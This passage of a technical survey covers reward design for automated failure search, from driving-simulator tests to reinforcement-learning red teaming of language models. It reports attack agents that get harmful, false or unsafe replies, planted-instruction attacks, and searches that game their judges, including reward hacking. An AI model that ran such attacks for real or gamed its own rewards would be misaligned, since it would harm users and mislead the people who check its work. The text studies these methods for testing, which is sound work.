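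$$R_E > L_{\text{near}} - L_{\text{fail}} - d.$$

With distances in nautical miles instead of feet, the 120 would shrink to 0.02 and the bonus would have to be almost 160.

A bonus that is too small can even make the search discard failures it has already found. The tree search of Lee and colleagues keeps the run with the highest total reward and returns it at the end. If it found both runs in the table with a bonus of zero, it would return the near miss and drop the failure. Saving every failure separately prevents this and adds almost no overhead.

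Lee and colleagues say that the gap between the bonus and the distance penalty must be large enough, but their derivation obscures why. Its last line replaces the sum of log-likelihoods with the product of the likelihoods. This preserves the ranking of two failures, which have the same bonus, but not necessarily the ranking of a failure and a near miss. In the example, the likelihoods are so small that with products the failure scores about zero and the near miss about −120, so the failure ranks higher even without a bonus. With the logarithms that the search actually uses, the failure ranks below the near miss.

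The exact condition is hard to apply in advance, because nobody knows the likelihood of the best failure before finding it. A cautious version needs only the log-likelihood of the most likely run, which follows from the probability model, and the log-likelihood of the least likely failure the team would still want to see. If these are −60 and −500, any bonus above 440 is enough, because every failure of interest will then score above −60, the highest score a safe run can get.

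Setting the bonus to a million instead of calculating it corrects the best policy but can leave the search exploring too little. Suppose tree search has tried one branch 100 times and found a single failure in it. That failure raises the branch's average reward by 10,000. If the exploration constant $c$ is 100 and the search has made 1,000 visits in total, the exploration term for a branch with one visit is only about 263. The search will therefore keep returning to the first failure for a very long time. A bonus a little above the bound avoids this, as does raising $c$ along with the bonus.

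If the search also earns a heuristic reward at every step, the bonus for finding a failure should exceed the largest possible reward per step multiplied by the number of steps in the longest run. This prevents reward flooding, in which the search can earn more by accumulating heuristic rewards than by finding a failure.

### A driving study that seemed to beat random testing

The best-documented case of misleading guidance comes from a pair of driving studies. The original, *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022), introduced a method called MORLOT and used it to test TransFuser, a neural network that drives using a camera and a laser scanner. At the time, TransFuser was the highest-ranked publicly available program on a leaderboard for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator.

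TransFuser had to drive three routes: a straight road, a left turn and a right turn. The search agent controlled a vehicle that started 10 metres in front of it, a pedestrian, and the weather and light. At each step it chose one of 17 small changes, such as raising the front vehicle's throttle by 0.1 or thickening the fog slightly. Its aim was to make TransFuser violate as many as possible of six requirements:

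- R1: keep to the lane.
- R2: do not hit the vehicle in front.
- R3: do not hit the pedestrian.
- R4: do not hit fixed objects such as traffic lights and signs.
- R5: reach the destination in time.
- R6: obey traffic lights.

For the first five, the reward at each step was

$$\begin{cases} 1/\text{distance} & \text{if the distance to a violation is above zero}\\ 1{,}000{,}000 & \text{if a violation occurs.}\end{cases}$$

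The reward for R6 was large for a violation and zero otherwise. MORLOT kept a separate table for each requirement, with an estimate of the future reward for every change in every situation it had met. At each step it picked the requirement with the highest reward at the previous step, among those not yet violated, and usually made the change with the highest estimate in that requirement's table. This was meant to focus the search on whichever violation seemed closest.

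Ul Haq and colleagues reported that MORLOT was significantly better than random search and two established search methods. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues repeated the comparison with random search in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) and found no such advantage.

The difference came from how the program detected violations. A setting in the published code, at first undocumented, determined whether the program used the simulator's own sensors to detect collisions and lane departures or relied only on distances between objects. The default was to use only distances, and in most collisions the distance came close to the threshold without crossing it. Random search therefore missed those collisions, but MORLOT detected them because its code set the distance to the threshold whenever a sensor reported a violation.

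Giamattei and colleagues therefore ran random search both ways. They gave each method 20 four-hour runs on each route, for a total of 720 hours. The table shows the average violations per run, with MORLOT first and random search with sensors second.

| Requirement | Straight | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, lane | 0.15; 0.20 | 5.85; 4.90 | 0; 0 |
| R2, vehicle in front | 1.40; 1.50 | 9.60; 9.20 | 0.60; 0.45 |
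| R3, pedestrian | 3.80; 3.85 | 0.85; 1.25 | 3.05; 3.10 |
| R4, fixed objects | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 0; 0 |
| R5, arrival in time | 0.75; 0.65 | 0; 0 | 0.55; 0.55 |
| R6, traffic lights | 0.05; 0 | 0.05; 0 | 1.25; 1.20 |
| Total | 6.15; 6.20 | 16.35; 15.35 | 5.45; 5.30 |

When violations were judged by distance alone, random search found only 1.70, 5.50 and 1.10 violations, which would have made MORLOT look three to five times as good. When collisions were measured the same way for both methods, the two were practically equal in total violations and in how many of the six requirements they violated at least once. The statistical tests and the averages both suggest that MORLOT has little useful advantage over random search on these routes.

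### Effort spent on a nearly impossible violation

Giamattei and colleagues traced the result partly to the learning method. MORLOT's tables treat two situations as the same only if all 19 of their variables match, including positions, speeds and accelerations. The agent therefore almost never encountered the same situation twice and could rarely use the estimates it had stored. Its tables grew almost in proportion to the number of steps.

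The simulation budget was small too. Ul Haq and colleagues give an average of five minutes per simulation, so four hours allow about 48 simulations, while tools in the ARCH-COMP competition normally get up to 1,500. MORLOT also chose most of its early changes at random, reducing the random share from 100% to 10% over the first 48 minutes.

The rewards were a second cause. The reward for arriving late was highest at the start of the route and fell as the car drove on, almost regardless of what the search agent did. The reward for traffic lights was sparse.

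The reward for hitting a fixed object harmed the search most. MORLOT usually violated the easy requirements first and then had to choose among the rest. R4, the requirement not to hit a fixed object, had one of the highest average rewards, 6.8, compared with 1.7 for leaving the lane and 0.8 for arriving late. MORLOT therefore chose R4 and spent the rest of its budget trying to violate it, but no method hit a fixed object in any of the 180 four-hour runs.

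R4's reward is probably high because traffic lights and signs stand beside the road, so even a car that drives perfectly passes close to them. Closeness to a sign is a poor predictor of hitting it. Ul Haq and colleagues had scaled every distance to between 0 and 1 so that each requirement would count equally, but equal ranges did not make the rewards comparable. This resembles the scale problem in temporal logic, except that here it determines which violation the search targets.

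A simple remedy is to follow the requirement with the most recent progress, as Zhang and colleagues do with their bandit method. A high but unchanging reward would then stop guiding the search. Another is to vary the weights given to the requirements. In *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared a learner that draws new weights at the start of each run with one that adds all the rewards together with equal weights, using a different driving program on six roads. The two were about equally effective in many cases. Varying the weights produced more scenarios with violations and a wider range of them, while the fixed sum produced more severe violations. Keeping requirements apart therefore has some benefits, but the choice of rewards still matters.

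### A better learner that reversed

Giamattei and colleagues then removed some of these obstacles. They kept only R2, a collision with the vehicle in front, because it was neither trivial nor impossible on any route. They replaced the tables with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates future reward and can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. They kept the same reward formula but now ended a run when the cars collided or when TransFuser overtook the other vehicle, after which a collision was no longer possible.

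They compared the network with random search and with a table for the same single requirement, again with 20 four-hour runs per route. The table still did no better than random search. The network found about twice as many collisions as either on the straight road and the right turn, but significantly fewer than random search on the left turn. On the straight road, it found its first collision an hour earlier on average, although the overall difference in speed there was not statistically significant.

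The network had learned to move the front vehicle backwards, towards TransFuser. This reduced the distance between them and raised the reward at every step. On the right turn it eventually led to collisions, but on the left turn the front vehicle got closer without a collision.

| Route | Did the network reduce the distance over time? | Collisions compared with random search |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | No more than the other methods | About twice as many |
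| Left turn | Yes | Fewer |
| Right turn | Yes | About twice as many |

Greater closeness was associated with more collisions on only one of the three routes. Giamattei and colleagues suggest that the large reward for a collision, rather than closeness, may have guided the network on the straight road.

Random search did well on the left turn because of the road layout. An obstacle stood straight ahead of the front vehicle at the beginning of the curve. Only four of the 17 possible changes affected the vehicle's throttle or steering, and random changes tended to cancel out. The vehicle therefore usually drove straight into the obstacle and stopped with its tail in TransFuser's lane, and TransFuser failed to avoid the stopped vehicle. The network learned to steer away from the path that led to this failure.

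This experiment separates two of the premises quite well. The table and the network had the same reward, so the table failed to beat random search because it didn't learn from that reward. The network did learn, but on the left turn learning made it worse, because nearness no longer predicted collisions once the agent was optimising it. A learner too weak to optimise a bad reward can avoid this problem.

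The best policy under this reward was probably still to cause a collision. Giamattei and colleagues set the reward for closeness between 0 and 100 per step, and the reward for a collision at a million. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earned the full 100 at every step forever would have a total discounted reward of $100/(1-0.99)$, or 10,000, which is a hundredth of the reward for an immediate collision. But an agent that has hardly ever experienced a collision cannot have learned this, while it receives the closeness reward at every step. Even with accurate value estimates, an agent earning the full 100 per step would do better to stay close than to try a manoeuvre that has less than a 1% chance of an immediate collision and otherwise ends the run.

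More training might have corrected the behaviour on the left turn, but nobody has tested this. The evidence also comes from one driving program with one starting position per route. It shows convincingly that an inverse-distance reward can mislead a capable search agent, but it is much less useful for estimating how often this happens.

Giamattei and colleagues suggest several improvements but did not test them. The reward could use the probability of a collision, calculated from speeds and positions as well as distance, to distinguish two vehicles on a collision course from two that merely stay close. The agent could receive positions relative to the tested car instead of map coordinates, so that it could apply what it learned in one place to other parts of the road. It could also choose whole manoeuvres, such as "change lane", and wait to see their effect. *Dynasto* already uses such manoeuvres,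 which a lower-level controller turns into steering and acceleration.

### Paying for progress with potential-based shaping

The reversing vehicle earned reward for every step it stayed close. An alternative is to reward it only for getting closer and to subtract that reward when it moves away. Potential-based shaping does this without changing the best policy.

The method addresses a problem that Randløv and Alstrøm described in 1998. They rewarded an agent for progress towards a goal as it learned to ride a simulated bicycle there, and it learned to ride in loops, collecting the reward for progress on each lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed which extra rewards an agent cannot exploit in this way.

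The designer first chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that measures how promising each state is. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent receives its original reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a run of $T$ steps, these extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

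In this telescoping sum, every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. Riding in a loop earns nothing overall because the potential is the same at the end of a lap as at the start.

If the final potential is zero, shaping adds only $-\Phi(s_0)$ to a run's total reward. This amount depends only on the starting state, so the agent cannot change it, and whichever policy was best before is still best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any extra reward of another form may change the best policy.

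Suppose two aircraft start 3,000 feet apart and the potential is the negative of the smallest distance between them so far. AST does not discount rewards, so $\gamma$ is 1. In the first run the aircraft come within 120 feet of each other, and in the second they stay at least 2,600 feet apart.

| Step | Run 1: smallest distance | Run 1: extra reward | Run 2: smallest distance | Run 2: extra reward |
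|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2,800 | 200 |
| 2 | 120 | 1,380 | 2,600 | 200 |
| End of run, potential set to zero | | 120 | | 2,600 |
| Total | | 3,000 | | 3,000 |

The first run earns most of its reward early, when it can encourage the agent to continue, while the second earns most of it at the end, in effect getting back what it lost earlier.

### The condition at the end of a run

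The guarantee depends on that last row. Without it, the runs would earn 2,880 and 400, and the agent would have an incentive to end near the other aircraft whether or not it caused a failure. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that the original guarantee covers endless tasks and runs that end in a state with zero potential. Researchers often cut runs off after a fixed number of steps, when the potential may have any value. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) notes that the potential must also be set to zero at these cut-offs. This matters in failure search because most safe runs end only when time runs out.

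Subtracting 3,000 from the unrefunded totals of 2,880 and 400 gives −120 and −2,600, the miss-distance penalties in AST. AST's reward is therefore equivalent to shaping without the condition at the end, which explains why miss distance can change its best policy.

Even with the condition restored, the reward still needs a failure bonus. In the earlier example, the near miss and the failure would score only their log-likelihoods, −100 and −260, plus the same constant. The bonus would have to exceed 160 instead of 40, because the near miss would no longer lose 120 for its distance. Müller and Kudenko point out more generally that the incentive to reach the goal must come from the original reward. Shaping cannot create that incentive because it doesn't change which behavior scores best under the original reward.

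Correct shaping doesn't guide tree search, which credits each disturbance with all the reward that follows it. From a given state $s$, the shaping rewards that follow always add up to $-\Phi(s)$, whichever disturbance the search chooses, so they raise or lower all the options equally. A user who replaces the miss-distance penalty with correct shaping would gain a guarantee but lose the guidance that the penalty gave the search.

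Shaping works with methods such as Q-learning, which update an estimate after each step rather than at the end of the run. Even with these methods, designers sometimes give up the guarantee for speed. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* deliberately leaves non-zero potentials at the end of a run to strengthen the guidance, and relies on the rest of its procedure to recover the best policy. A similar compromise is less of a problem in failure search than in robot training. Failure search produces a set of failures that a separate test has confirmed, so an imperfect final policy does little harm if the search found failures along the way.

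### Why shaping cannot rescue a bad heuristic

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that a potential affects a Q-learning agent in the same way as a change to its initial estimates. The paper compares an agent that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to its estimate for every action in state $s$. Given the same experience, both agents change their estimates by the same amounts. They also choose actions with the same probabilities under the usual rules, which depend only on the differences between estimates.

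A potential is therefore a first guess about which states are valuable. A good guess reduces the exploration the agent needs, but the agent has to unlearn a bad one. On the left turn, a potential based on distance would still have rewarded the agent for reversing towards TransFuser. This reward would have stopped once the agent was close, so the mistake might have been easier to correct. But the agent would still have had to discover without the potential's help that the way to cause a collision was to stop with the vehicle's tail in the lane.

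Wiewiora points out that if the starting estimates are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach a goal even once. With optimistic estimates in a task without randomness, the time grows only polynomially. This difference matters more to failure search than the eventual best policy does, because the search depends on reaching a failure for the first time.

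Even a perfect potential can fail in practice. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a grid of 25 by 25 squares, using the true value of each square as its potential. When all the agent's estimates started at 1 or at −1, it had not learned a reliable path after 100,000 steps. When the estimates started at 0, it learned quickly, but its performance took longer to settle. Starting them at 0.01 solved that problem. Müller and Kudenko propose adding a suitable constant to the potential everywhere except at the end of a run, which compensates for unsuitable starting estimates without changing the ranking of states.

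Discounting can also cause the shaping reward to favor moving away from a failure. Suppose the potential is minus the distance between two aircraft, they are 1,000 feet apart, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. If they stay 1,000 feet apart, the shaping reward is $-990 + 1{,}000$, or 10. They can drift up to 10 feet further apart in a step and the reward is still positive. The total over a whole run remains correct, but an agent learning from its first few steps is rewarded for moving the wrong way. Setting $\gamma$ to 1, which suits runs of limited length, avoids this.

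Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sums up the theory as guaranteeing safety without establishing any benefit. The measured benefit is sometimes small. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which used a humanoid robot, learning was only marginally faster with potential-based shaping than with ordinary shaping. But potential-based shaping was much less sensitive to the size of the extra rewards, which could reduce the trial and error a specialist needs to tune weights.

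The theory also allows a specialist to revise the potential during a search, which helps if early runs reveal a mistake. Each step must use the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new potential for the state it enters. Bahrpeyma warns that when a learner stores and reuses past steps, updating the second potential in a stored step but not the first means the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee is lost.

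### Failures that exist only in the simulator

A search can also satisfy the failure test itself without finding a real failure. The simulator computes everything in the reward, including distances and collisions, so a defect in the simulator can look like a weakness in the system under test.

AST is especially vulnerable to this because its likelihood term covers only the disturbances, so a collision caused by faulty physics isn't penalized for being impossible. Suppose a defect turns a routine run with a log-likelihood of −20 into a collision, while the most likely real collision has a log-likelihood of −160. AST will return the false collision as the most likely failure, and improving the search will make it do so more reliably.

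Defects can also hide real failures. In a simulator with half-second steps, a car 4.5 metres long driving at 25 miles per hour moves 5.6 metres per step. If the simulator checks for collisions only at the end of each step, it misses a 1.1-metre gap between the car's successive positions. The car can pass through a pedestrian standing in that gap without the simulator recording a collision. The run still gets a high score for nearness, so the search may produce many more like it without ever recording a collision.

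The two ways of detecting collisions in CARLA show how large such effects can be. On the left turn, the sensors recorded random search hitting the vehicle in front 9.2 times per run, while the distance check recorded no collisions. A search agent that relied on distances alone would have earned more reward as it approached the other car, but it would never have received the formula's highest reward, the million for a collision.

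Engineers can expose some of these defects by replaying each failure with time steps half as long and holding each disturbance for two steps. A collision that disappears in the replay is worth checking, but it may still be real, because a tiny change in timing can also prevent a crash that only narrowly happened.

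## Rewards for finding failures in language models

Failures in language models are harder to define than collisions in a driving simulator. Engineers seldom disagree about whether two simulated cars touched, but one reader may find a reply insulting while another finds it merely blunt. There is also no measure of how close an acceptable reply is to a harmful one. The disturbance is a prompt, and changing one word can reverse its meaning, so small changes to a promising prompt may not bring the search closer to a failure.

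Tests of language models usually replace miss distance with the score of a judge, a model that reads a reply and estimates how likely it is to count as a failure. With a threshold, the same score also serves as the failure test. This saves work but removes a safeguard. In driving tests, a separate collision check still shows that nothing crashed when a search agent exploits a flaw in the distance reward. A flaw in the judge affects both the reward and the count of failures.

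### The loop and its objective

Most of this work follows a loop from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

1. The search agent, itself a language model, writes a prompt.
2. The tested model replies.
3. The judge scores the reply.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the agent more likely to write prompts like those that scored well.

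The judge in that work was a classifier that estimated $r$, the probability that a reply was offensive, and the reward was $-\log(1-r)$. This reward rises by 2.3 as $r$ goes from 0 to 0.9, and by another 2.3 as $r$ goes from 0.9 to 0.99. The agent therefore gains as much from raising $r$ on a reply already rated as very likely offensive as from getting such a reply at all. Using $r$ itself as the reward would avoid this.

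The judge's score needs other terms beside it. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, give an objective that covers most later versions. Slightly simplified, the agent maximises the average of

$$J(y) \;-\; \beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)} \;-\; \lambda_E\log\pi(x) \;+\; \lambda_N N(x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply and $J$ the judge's score. $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the agent writes $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the same probability for an ordinary language model. The second term keeps prompts fluent, because without it the agent can drift into nonsense that happens to score well. The third rewards randomness, so that the agent does not always write the same prompt. The last, $N(x)$, rewards prompts that differ from those it has already tried.

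The weights can change which of two strings gets the higher reward. Suppose a nonsense string gets 0.95 from the judge and has a log-ratio of 60 in the second term, while a readable question gets 0.70 and has a log-ratio of 10. With $\beta=0.01$ and no other terms, the nonsense totals 0.35 and the question 0.60, so the question gets the higher reward. With $\beta=0.001$, the totals are 0.89 and 0.69, so the nonsense does.

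Fluency plays the same part here as log-likelihood does in AST. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) use a similar objective to make a model produce a chosen reply. They show that when fluency and randomness both have a weight of 1, the best agent samples prompts in proportion to how likely each is to have preceded that reply. If randomness had a weight of zero, the best agent would always write the single most likely prompt, just as AST searches for the single most likely failure. The likelihoods come from a language model, not from records of what users type.

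An agent can also game a fluency term. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) studies this in ordinary training, where a small model had to follow checkable instructions and earned a bonus for replies whose likelihood was within a set range. Without the lower limit, the model followed far more instructions, but its quality score fell from 3.98 to 2.16. Without the upper limit, quality fell to 3.51 and replies grew 60% longer. Very probable text is often bland or padded, so a failure search should probably cap its fluency reward too.

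### Where expert knowledge enters

Specialists shape the search mainly through the judge. Their broadest contribution is a list of policy categories. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) took the highest score from OpenAI's Moderation API, which scores text against several categories of unsafe content.

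A rubric describes one behaviour in words. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o extract thousands of descriptions of disordered behaviour from the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, and turned each into a question about the tested model's reply. The psychiatrists who wrote the manual had already done the hard work of describing the behaviours, so the rubrics needed almost no new expert time.

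Some faults can be detected with an exact rule, such as Perez and colleagues' example of a short program that checks a reply for a social security number. Such a rule is hard to fool but gives no reward for near misses. Specialists can also supply example failures. For instance, Perez and colleagues trained their classifier for offensive language on recorded conversations between people and chatbots.

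### Collapse onto a few prompts

Perez and colleagues tested a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. An untrained search agent wrote 500,000 questions, of which 3.7% drew an offensive reply. Reinforcement learning with the weakest fluency penalty raised that rate to over 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the same word. A stronger penalty made the questions more varied but drew fewer offensive replies.

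Hong and colleagues attribute the collapse to training, which makes the first few successful prompts more probable, while neither the judge's score nor the fluency term rewards the agent for trying different ones. They added novelty bonuses that compare each new prompt with all earlier ones, both by shared word sequences and by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. In a test on completing film reviews, this produced more variety than a stronger fluency penalty or more random sampling, with about as many toxic replies. A reward for randomness alone helped only slightly, because it doesn't take earlier prompts into account and the agent can keep returning to the same few ideas.

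The printed formula for the embedding bonus adds up a prompt's similarity to every earlier prompt. After 10,000 prompts with an average similarity of 0.3, the penalty before weighting would be 3,000, while the judge's score is at most 1. The code may divide the sum by the number of prompts. Comparing each prompt with only the most similar earlier prompt, as Beutel and colleagues do, avoids the problem.

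In their best-known result, Hong and colleagues report 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from LLaMA2-7b-chat, a model with extensive safety training. Judging by the published examples, the number of toxic replies is probably well below 196. In one example, the model tells the user that college football is not a real activity, and the classifier gives the reply a 51% chance of being toxic. In another, the model says that the user is a language model and cannot become a doctor, and the classifier gives that reply a 94% chance. Few people would call these replies toxic, but they are wrong and rather condescending, so the search did find odd behaviour.

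Beutel and colleagues compared several rewards in attacks on GPT-4 Turbo. In their method, a language model first lists many goals for the search agent. The agent then makes several attempts at each goal, and the method rewards it for making each attempt different from earlier ones. One version removes the part of each embedding that reflects the goal, so only differences in style count. The table shows averages over three training runs, with variety measured by differences between embeddings.

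| Reward | Variety | Variety of style | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Judge's score | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Judge's score and the novelty bonus of Hong and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Separate goals, one attempt each in training | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Separate goals, several attempts, style only | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

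Using separate goals restored much of the lost variety but modestly reduced success. The novelty bonus did worse here than in its original tests, but its success rate varied by 0.42 between runs, so three runs are weak evidence about how well it works. Beutel and colleagues also found that its prompts looked fairly uniform to a human reader, even though they scored as varied.

The problem persists in newer models. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-parameter agent with a reward of 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise, while retraining the tested model to refuse the successful attacks. For each of 26 harmful requests, Tava measured how far apart the agent's prompts were. After 24 updates, this spread had fallen to between 61% and 63% of its starting value in all three runs. Meanwhile, the agent's success rate against a frozen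 copy of the tested model rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

In two of the three runs, the spread first increased, to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value, and in one run it stayed above the starting value for eight updates, so early checks of variety would have looked reassuring. Tava tested only this reward, so the experiment does not show whether a novelty bonus would have prevented the decline.

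### A rule for every goal

Beutel and colleagues had a language model list goals and write a yes-or-no criterion for each. If the goal is to make the tested model recommend daily exercise to someone who asked about something else, the judge answers "does this text urge daily exercise?" and its probability of "yes" becomes the reward. This gives every goal its own failure test without a specialist having to write it.

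Training worked best where the rule was the only measure of success. In tests with irrelevant instructions planted in web pages and other outside text, trained agents succeeded in 32% to 42% of attempts, compared with 2% for an untrained agent. The same kind of judge gave the reward and counted the successes, so the trained agents may have achieved some of these successes by gaming the judge.

For unsafe replies, the reward was the average of the rule's score and the Moderation score. The agents mostly optimized for the Moderation score and ignored the rule. Their success rate was 79% to 89% according to Moderation, but according to the rule it was only 15% with single attempts and 3% with repeated ones. The agents had found ways to get unsafe text, but usually not the kind the goal described.

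Averaging makes this likely, because a prompt that scores 0.95 on Moderation and 0.05 on the rule averages 0.50, the same as one that scores 0.50 on both. Multiplying would favour the balanced prompt, giving it 0.25 and the other about 0.05. Beutel and colleagues multiplied the other parts of their reward for this reason, and mention that these two could be multiplied as well. But a product stays near zero until both scores rise, so the agent would have less to learn from at first.

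### Defining the failure first

All of these searches began with a judge or a written criterion. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, question how useful this is, because developers with a classifier that already recognises the failures could use it to filter the model's training data or replies instead of searching. Hong and colleagues answer that filtering replies is expensive, and that sometimes no reply may pass. Both points are fair, but the objection from Casper, Lin and colleagues applies strongly to well-known faults such as insults, for which good filters exist.

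Casper and colleagues therefore started without a classifier when they wanted to make GPT-3 state falsehoods. First they sampled many statements from the model and picked a varied subset. Then contractors labelled 20,000 of them, and the team trained classifiers on the labels. Finally, a search agent used the classifiers' score as its reward, with a bonus for varied prompts.

The team changed its definition of failure after looking at the statements. Many were opinions, or were too vague or obscure to call true or false, so the team added a third label, "neither". Even with this label, two annotators agreed on only 60.5% of statements. In 11.7% of cases, one called the statement true and the other called it false.

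The search raised the share of replies that the classifiers labeled false from 30% to 74%. For comparison, the team repeated the search with classifiers trained on an existing set of true and false claims. These classifiers labeled 95% of the resulting replies false, but the replies were mostly toxic or violent text that made no factual claim. The classifiers had only two labels, so they had to label such text true or false, and the agent exploited this.

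Comparing the classifiers' outputs with human labels could have warned of the problem before any search. People had labelled 22% of the sampled statements false. The classifiers trained on the new labels classified 30% as false, and those trained on the existing data classified 61% as false.

Labels from ChatGPT did not work either. They matched the human labels for 54% of statements, compared with 60.5% agreement between people. But ChatGPT identified only about a quarter of the statements that people labelled false, which were the ones the search depended on. Classifiers trained on its labels also proved easy to exploit.

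The 74% figure should also be read with some caution, because it comes from the same classifiers that supplied the reward. The agent settled on American politics, a subject almost absent from the labelled statements. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifiers had learned something general about falsehood. It could also mean that the agent had found a subject on which the classifiers' scores were unreliable, and several of the published replies are too garbled to be true or false. Human labels for a few hundred of the final replies would help settle the question.

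Without the variety bonus, the agent wrote the same prompt in 61 of 100 samples. In a smaller test on toxic language, the agent without the bonus repeated two ordinary words and never got a toxic reply, so an agent can collapse onto repetitive prompts that don't elicit failures.

### Training an agent on a description

More recent search agents take a description of a behaviour as input, so one trained agent can look for thousands of different behaviours. Li and colleagues call theirs investigators. The main difficulty is that the tested model may almost never show the behaviour, which leaves the judge with nothing to reward.

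They deal with this in two stages. First, a model writes a reply that satisfies the rubric according to a judge called the verifier. The investigator then looks for a prompt that makes the tested model give that reply, and its reward is the log-probability of the reply given the prompt. This reward works much like a miss distance. Suppose a reply has ten words, and under the present prompt the tested model gives each a probability of 1%. The whole reply then has a probability of $10^{-20}$. A prompt that raises each word's probability to 10% raises the total to $10^{-10}$. Both totals are too small for the reply to turn up in practice, but the reward rises from −46 to −23. An earlier version that used only the verifier's score, with no intermediate reply, did significantly worse.

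The investigator first learns to guess prompts from replies, using ordinary pairs of prompts and replies. It then writes several prompts for each target, and training teaches it to prefer whichever gives the target a higher probability. This causes collapse too, often onto prompts that simply ask the model to repeat the target text. Further rounds therefore use the reward

$$\log p(y\mid x) - \lambda \log q(x\mid y),$$

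where $p$ is the tested model and $q$ is a mixture of the investigators from earlier rounds. A prompt that they would readily have written has a high $q$ and earns less. Unlike a bonus based on text similarity, this penalises a habit, even when the habit produces differently worded prompts for different targets.

In a test on ordinary web text, preference training raised the average log-probability of the target from −1.23 to −0.92 but more than halved the randomness of the prompts. A mixture of four rounds had a lower average, −1.15, but its best prompt out of several reached −0.53, compared with −0.62 for the first round alone. This trade-off suits failure search, because one successful prompt is enough.

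The investigators used rubrics to search Llama 3.1 8B for 3,600 common misconceptions and 3,804 disordered behaviours. With 25 prompts per rubric, the full method succeeded for 85% of the misconceptions and 81% of the behaviours. Investigators that had only learned to guess prompts from replies reached 82% and 76%, so training on the reward added a few percentage points. It helped much more with harmful requests that the model usually refused, where preference training raised success from 42% to 98%.

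Each rubric for misconceptions specifies a particular wrong answer, and the verifier checks whether the reply supports it. The verifier can do this by comparing the two texts, without knowing the truth, but this method ignores context. One published success concerns the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The prompt is a horror story told by the victim, and the model continues the story. The verifier scored the continuation as a hallucination, though most readers would call it fiction.

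Counting the best of 25 prompts also magnifies the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it has a 72% chance of flagging at least one of 25 harmless replies. Errors on similar prompts probably occur together, which would lower this figure, but training also pushes the investigator toward whatever the judge overrates. In these experiments, the same 8-billion-parameter model served as both the verifier and the model under test. For harmful requests, Li and colleagues added a second judge to the reward, because a reply can start by agreeing to a request and then contain nothing harmful.

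In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann (2025) describes later work at Transluce, a non-profit research lab whose staff also worked on the investigators. Schwettmann points out that people cannot agree on what counts as sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement). One of the lab's tools therefore turns an intuitive description into a detailed rubric, which experts can correct before anyone uses it as a reward.

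For very rare behaviours, the lab uses a second model that proposes replies, and computes a lower bound on how strongly the tested model tends toward the behaviour. A standard bound of this kind is

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\,[J(y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log J(y) + \log p(y\mid x) - \log q(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $q$ is now the proposing model. Suppose it always proposes one reply, which the judge scores at 0.8 and the tested model would give once in a million times. The bound is −14.0. If a new prompt makes the reply ten times as likely, the bound rises to −11.7, although a thousand sampled replies would probably look no different. Using this smoother reward, an agent found a case in which a model advised a distressed user to injure themselves. The bound requires the tested model's probabilities as well as its text, which companies often do not provide.

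Schwettmann also notes that such agents do not show how often real users would encounter the behaviour. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses this question with RareTrap, a method that estimates how often severe replies would occur under a fixed probability distribution over prompts. In tests on ten open models, its estimates agreed closely with those from plain random sampling wherever both methods ran. Plain sampling cannot check the estimates for much rarer events, where RareTrap would be most useful.

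Other recent agents are not trained with rewards. In *AuditBench* (2026), a general-purpose model uses tools to investigate another model. Some of these tools generate a varied set of prompts, run them all and return the replies. Working without reward training avoids amplifying a judge's mistakes, but also means that the agent's discoveries are not reinforced.

### Searching for faults in the judge

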